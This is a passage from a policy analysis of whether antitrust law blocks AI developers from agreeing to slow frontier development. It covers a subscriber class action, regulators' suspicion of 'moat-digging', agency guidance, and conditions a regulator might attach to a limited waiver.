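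Safety might not be a good enough defense either. In 1978 an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. AI developers could argue that their case is different because a disaster would hurt people who never bought their products, but no court has ruled on that argument.

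In a 1984 case, the Court wrote that it ordinarily condemns limits on output *per se*, but it applied the more lenient rule of reason to limits on televised college football because a sports league can't exist without some agreement among its members. It still struck the limits down. AI developers would have a harder time getting the rule of reason applied, since they can make models without agreeing on anything.

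The developers are right that a signed pact to pause carries serious legal risk, but the law doesn't stop any of them from slowing down alone, publishing safety research or asking Congress to bind them all. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the law allows more joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. Miller is a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, a firm that could earn fees by helping companies do such work, but an official can check the argument by asking the Justice Department about specific proposals.

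### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent other subscribers across the country. They allege in *Buist v. Anthropic* that the companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly, and that this made subscriptions less valuable. They want an injunction and triple damages.

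Stan explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026) that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports. The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance, and describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". It also cites the July petition in which AI employees wrote about "intense competitive pressure", so a race claim has become evidence in an antitrust case.

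The plaintiffs cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, even though they don't object to companies asking for an exemption. They also don't object to a company slowing down alone, or allege that the safety concerns are fake. The request is weak evidence, because a company that had agreed to nothing might also ask for a waiver if it wanted to know what it could lawfully discuss. Judges can sometimes admit lobbying as evidence of a company's purpose, even though the law protects the lobbying itself. If using the request as evidence succeeds, developers will have a reason to stop raising legal doubts in public, and regulators will learn less from them.

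To win, the plaintiffs will have to show that the executives had an agreement and didn't just express similar views, because courts generally don't treat parallel behavior as proof of an agreement. They will also have to show harm, meaning that models would have improved faster without the alleged deal. That counterfactual is as hard to prove as a developer's claim that it would have slowed down without rivals. Press coverage up to early December mentions no ruling on these arguments.

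The suit supports the developers' claim that talking about a slowdown carries legal risk. But anyone can file a complaint, so a judge's decision to let the case proceed would be much stronger evidence.

### Is the waiver a way to avoid competition?

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of AI companies that wanted more safety rules and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. In October the Trump administration called the exemption request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to protect the companies from competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a "ruse" in their Washington Monthly article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

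A company could consistently want both a binding law and, because Congress is slow, a waiver that lets it coordinate until the law passes. A regulator can test Ferguson's suspicion simply by asking the companies to accept a waiver that ends as soon as a law replaces it. A company that wants the waiver only as a stopgap should have little reason to object.

A slowdown by the leaders alone would let other companies catch up, so the charge that an agreement to slow down is a "moat" depends on its terms. The charge is stronger if the agreement would also let the leaders set standards for newcomers or share useful research only among themselves.

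Developers could also profit from a slowdown without excluding competitors. Training new models is expensive, and subscribers might go on paying the same price for models that improve more slowly. A regulator should therefore ask how much each company expects to save. A company that expects savings might want the pact even without safety concerns, though the savings wouldn't show that its concerns were false.

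The charge also depends on how much the companies have asked for. Amodei wrote of a "narrow waiver", while Law360's October report describes companies seeking a broad exemption from both Congress and federal regulators. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill earlier in the year. A regulator can't judge any of these without the proposed text. Senator Josh Hawley has said there is "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption, so even a narrow one could have trouble in Congress.

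### Why many experts prefer guidance

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a group of antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards and calling them safety measures. Another thought an independent standards body could address the safety concerns under existing law. The Chamber is a business lobby that chose the experts and worded the question, so their answers aren't a survey of the profession. But most resisted a special favor for business, which one wouldn't expect if the Chamber had picked them to please its members.

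Guidance has a practical advantage because agencies can change it more easily than Congress can repeal a law. The agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. Ferguson voted against the withdrawal, so his doubts about the waiver don't mean he opposes guidance. By June 2026 the two agencies had opened a public inquiry into new guidelines, and some respondents asked them to protect joint safety work.

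A developer can also ask the Justice Department for a *business review letter*, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a specific plan. This gives an official a good way to test the claim that fear of antitrust law is holding a developer back. A developer with a detailed plan and a real fear of prosecution has a strong reason to ask for a letter, so if it has never asked, the official should find out why. The reason may be innocent, such as the months a review can take or a fear that the request will end up in a lawsuit. The agencies seem willing to listen. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a senior US official said in September that enforcers needed to hear more about the proposed collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

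But guidance and review letters don't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, a weakness that *Buist* makes obvious. They cover only what the federal agencies will do. If a signed pause is illegal *per se*, a favorable letter from the Justice Department won't make it legal. Guidance therefore works well for sharing test methods but poorly for a binding pause.

Congress could protect a pause in other ways. Felstead suggests amending a law that already makes courts apply the rule of reason to joint research and can limit damages to the actual loss instead of triple that amount. That law excludes agreements to restrict output, so Congress would need to add an exception for pauses that respond to specific dangers, with a time limit and regular review. Subscribers could still sue and recover their losses. Felstead works at a center concerned with AI risk and favors cooperation on safety,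 but he opposes a general exemption too.

### What to demand, and what to attach

A waiver is worthwhile only if the law is what is preventing a useful pause and the developers are willing to do what they promised once they have permission. Suppose a regulator thinks the first condition is 80% likely to be true and, if it is, the second is 60% likely. (These figures are invented.) The probability of both is 48%, which is below the 67% threshold for a broad, permanent waiver and the 57% threshold for the one-year version. If limiting the waiver to supervised talks about specific dangers halved the harm from a mistake again, to 0.5, and kept three-quarters of the benefit, the threshold would be 0.5 ÷ 1.25, or 40%. The regulator could then grant the narrow waiver but should refuse the other two.

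Before she does, she should require each developer to supply, separately and under penalty for false answers:

1. The exact text of the agreement it wants to make, including what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would decide.
2. Dated examples of safety projects that it dropped or narrowed for legal reasons. Its lawyers' advice is confidential, but the company can choose to disclose it.
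3. Any request it has made for a business review letter, and the answer.
4. Its training and release plans from before the talks began, so that officials can tell later whether it slowed down.
5. Its own forecasts of revenue and spending with and without a joint slowdown.

The regulator should also ask smaller developers and business customers what they would lose. They have a stronger reason than the leading companies to point out terms that would shut out newcomers.

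If the answers are good enough, the waiver should cover only named safety risks and exclude prices, customers, hiring and ordinary product plans. Amodei doesn't think officials need to be in the room, but the regulator should insist on it, or at least on full minutes, because the companies would have an obvious opportunity to discuss other things. Any developer able to train a comparable model should be free to join on the same terms. An evaluator whom the companies can't dismiss should check whether training slows.

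The waiver should end after a year, or sooner if Congress passes a binding law. To renew it, the developers should have to use the plans they submitted at the start to show which training runs or releases they delayed, and explain what safety work they did in the extra time.
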